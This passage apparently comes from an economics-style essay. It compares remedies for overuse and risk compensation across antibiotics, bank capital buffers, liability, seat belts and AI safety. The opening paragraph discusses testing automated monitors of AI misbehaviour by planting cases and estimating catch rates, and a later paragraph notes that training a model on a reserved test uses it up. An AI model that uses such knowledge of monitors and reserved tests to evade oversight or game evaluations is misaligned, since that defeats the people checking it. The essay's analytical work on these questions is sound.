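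Developers can test automated monitors in the same way, by planting examples of misbehaviour. If a monitor truly catches 80% of cases, its score on 100 planted cases could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88% by chance, so developers would need many hundreds of cases to confirm a real decline of a few points. Planting that many is still far quicker than waiting for enough accidents. As with airport images, a good score would be weak evidence that the monitor catches kinds of misbehaviour nobody had thought to plant.

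### Making the user bear the cost

People overuse a practice when part of the harm falls on others, and a charge equal to that part gives them a reason to take it into account. In the equations for reflexive erosion, one more use harms everyone else by (a·b/r)·u at steady use. Suppose this harm is 0.5u, and each user's own expected harm is 1 + 0.5u. People meet their most urgent needs first, so let the benefit of one more use be 10 − u.

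Without a charge, use grows to 6. At that level, one more use brings the user a benefit of 4 and a harm of 4, and it also does 3 of harm to other people. If users have to pay for the harm to others, use settles at 4.5. This is the best level of use, and it raises total benefit minus total harm from 18 to 20.25.

A charge on antibiotics would be hard to apply fairly. It would fall on a woman with a kidney infection as well as on someone who wants pills for a cold, and it would discourage poor patients more than rich ones, whatever their illness. Tayside's health service avoided these problems by paying medical practices to join its programme, without changing the price to patients.

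Liability makes people pay for harm after it happens, so it requires somebody to trace the harm to its cause. A court can often do that for a car crash, but nobody can trace the harm from resistance to the individual prescriptions that contributed to it.

Capital requirements make a bank's owners bear more of their own losses. In the earlier example, owners who had put in 10 gained on average from an even bet of 20 because their lenders bore half of any loss. If the rules had made them put in 20, they would have borne the whole loss, and their average gain would have been zero. The countercyclical buffer also penalizes owners, because a bank that falls below its requirement can keep operating but faces limits on what it can pay them, as BIS explains. The European evidence shows that banks raise capital when the rules require it, but Bedayo and Galán studied how much banks lent, not whether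 their owners chose safer loans.

AI developers could be held liable for the harm their systems do, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $1 billion, so liability would make it take only a tenth of the harm into account. A regulator could close some of the gap by requiring insurance or charging for the risk in advance. Either would require an estimate of the risk, and nobody has a reliable one for AI catastrophes. Liability is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms such as fraud, where courts can see the damage and companies can afford to pay.

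### What the remedies cost

Rationing an antibiotic leaves some patients without a drug that would help them. WHO tries to limit this harm by asking for sufficient supplies of all three groups worldwide, but a doctor may still hesitate to prescribe a Reserve drug until others have failed, and a seriously ill patient can get worse in the meantime. GARDP (2025), a partnership that develops antibiotics, has asked WHO to revise its definition of the Reserve group to fit clinical reality better, objecting that the definition considers only whether a drug works against bacteria resistant to several others. The objection may be valid even though developers of new drugs have an interest in wider use.

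Reserved AI tests involve a similar sacrifice. If one reveals a dangerous flaw, the developer will want to train the model on the test's examples, but doing so would use up the test. The developer should usually fix the flaw anyway and write a new test, which requires staff and time.

Capital buffers seem to do little harm, at least at the levels that European authorities have tried. Those affected were mainly customers of the banks with the least spare capital, who could borrow less for a while. A buffer of 5% might do more harm. Banks may also refuse to draw on their buffers in a crisis because they fear breaching the threshold, though the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision notes that they may be more willing once authorities explicitly release the buffers. If authorities are slow to do that, the buffers restrain lending in good times but don't support it in a crisis.

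The worst mistake would probably be to withhold a good safety measure for fear that people will offset it by taking more risks. Based on Cohen and Einav's estimates, which already include any change in how people drive, delaying a rise in seat belt use by a year to study risk compensation could have led to at least 1,500 more deaths in the United States.

The same reasoning applies to AI safety techniques, although the offset is much less certain. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one in four chance that developers will offset 150% of a technique's benefit, and otherwise expects an offset of 30%. The average is 60%, so publishing the technique does more good than harm on these assumptions. To justify withholding it, the researcher would have to put the chance of the 150% offset at about 58% or above. Even then, a limit on what developers may release could preserve the benefit, if the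 researcher could persuade a government to impose one in time.
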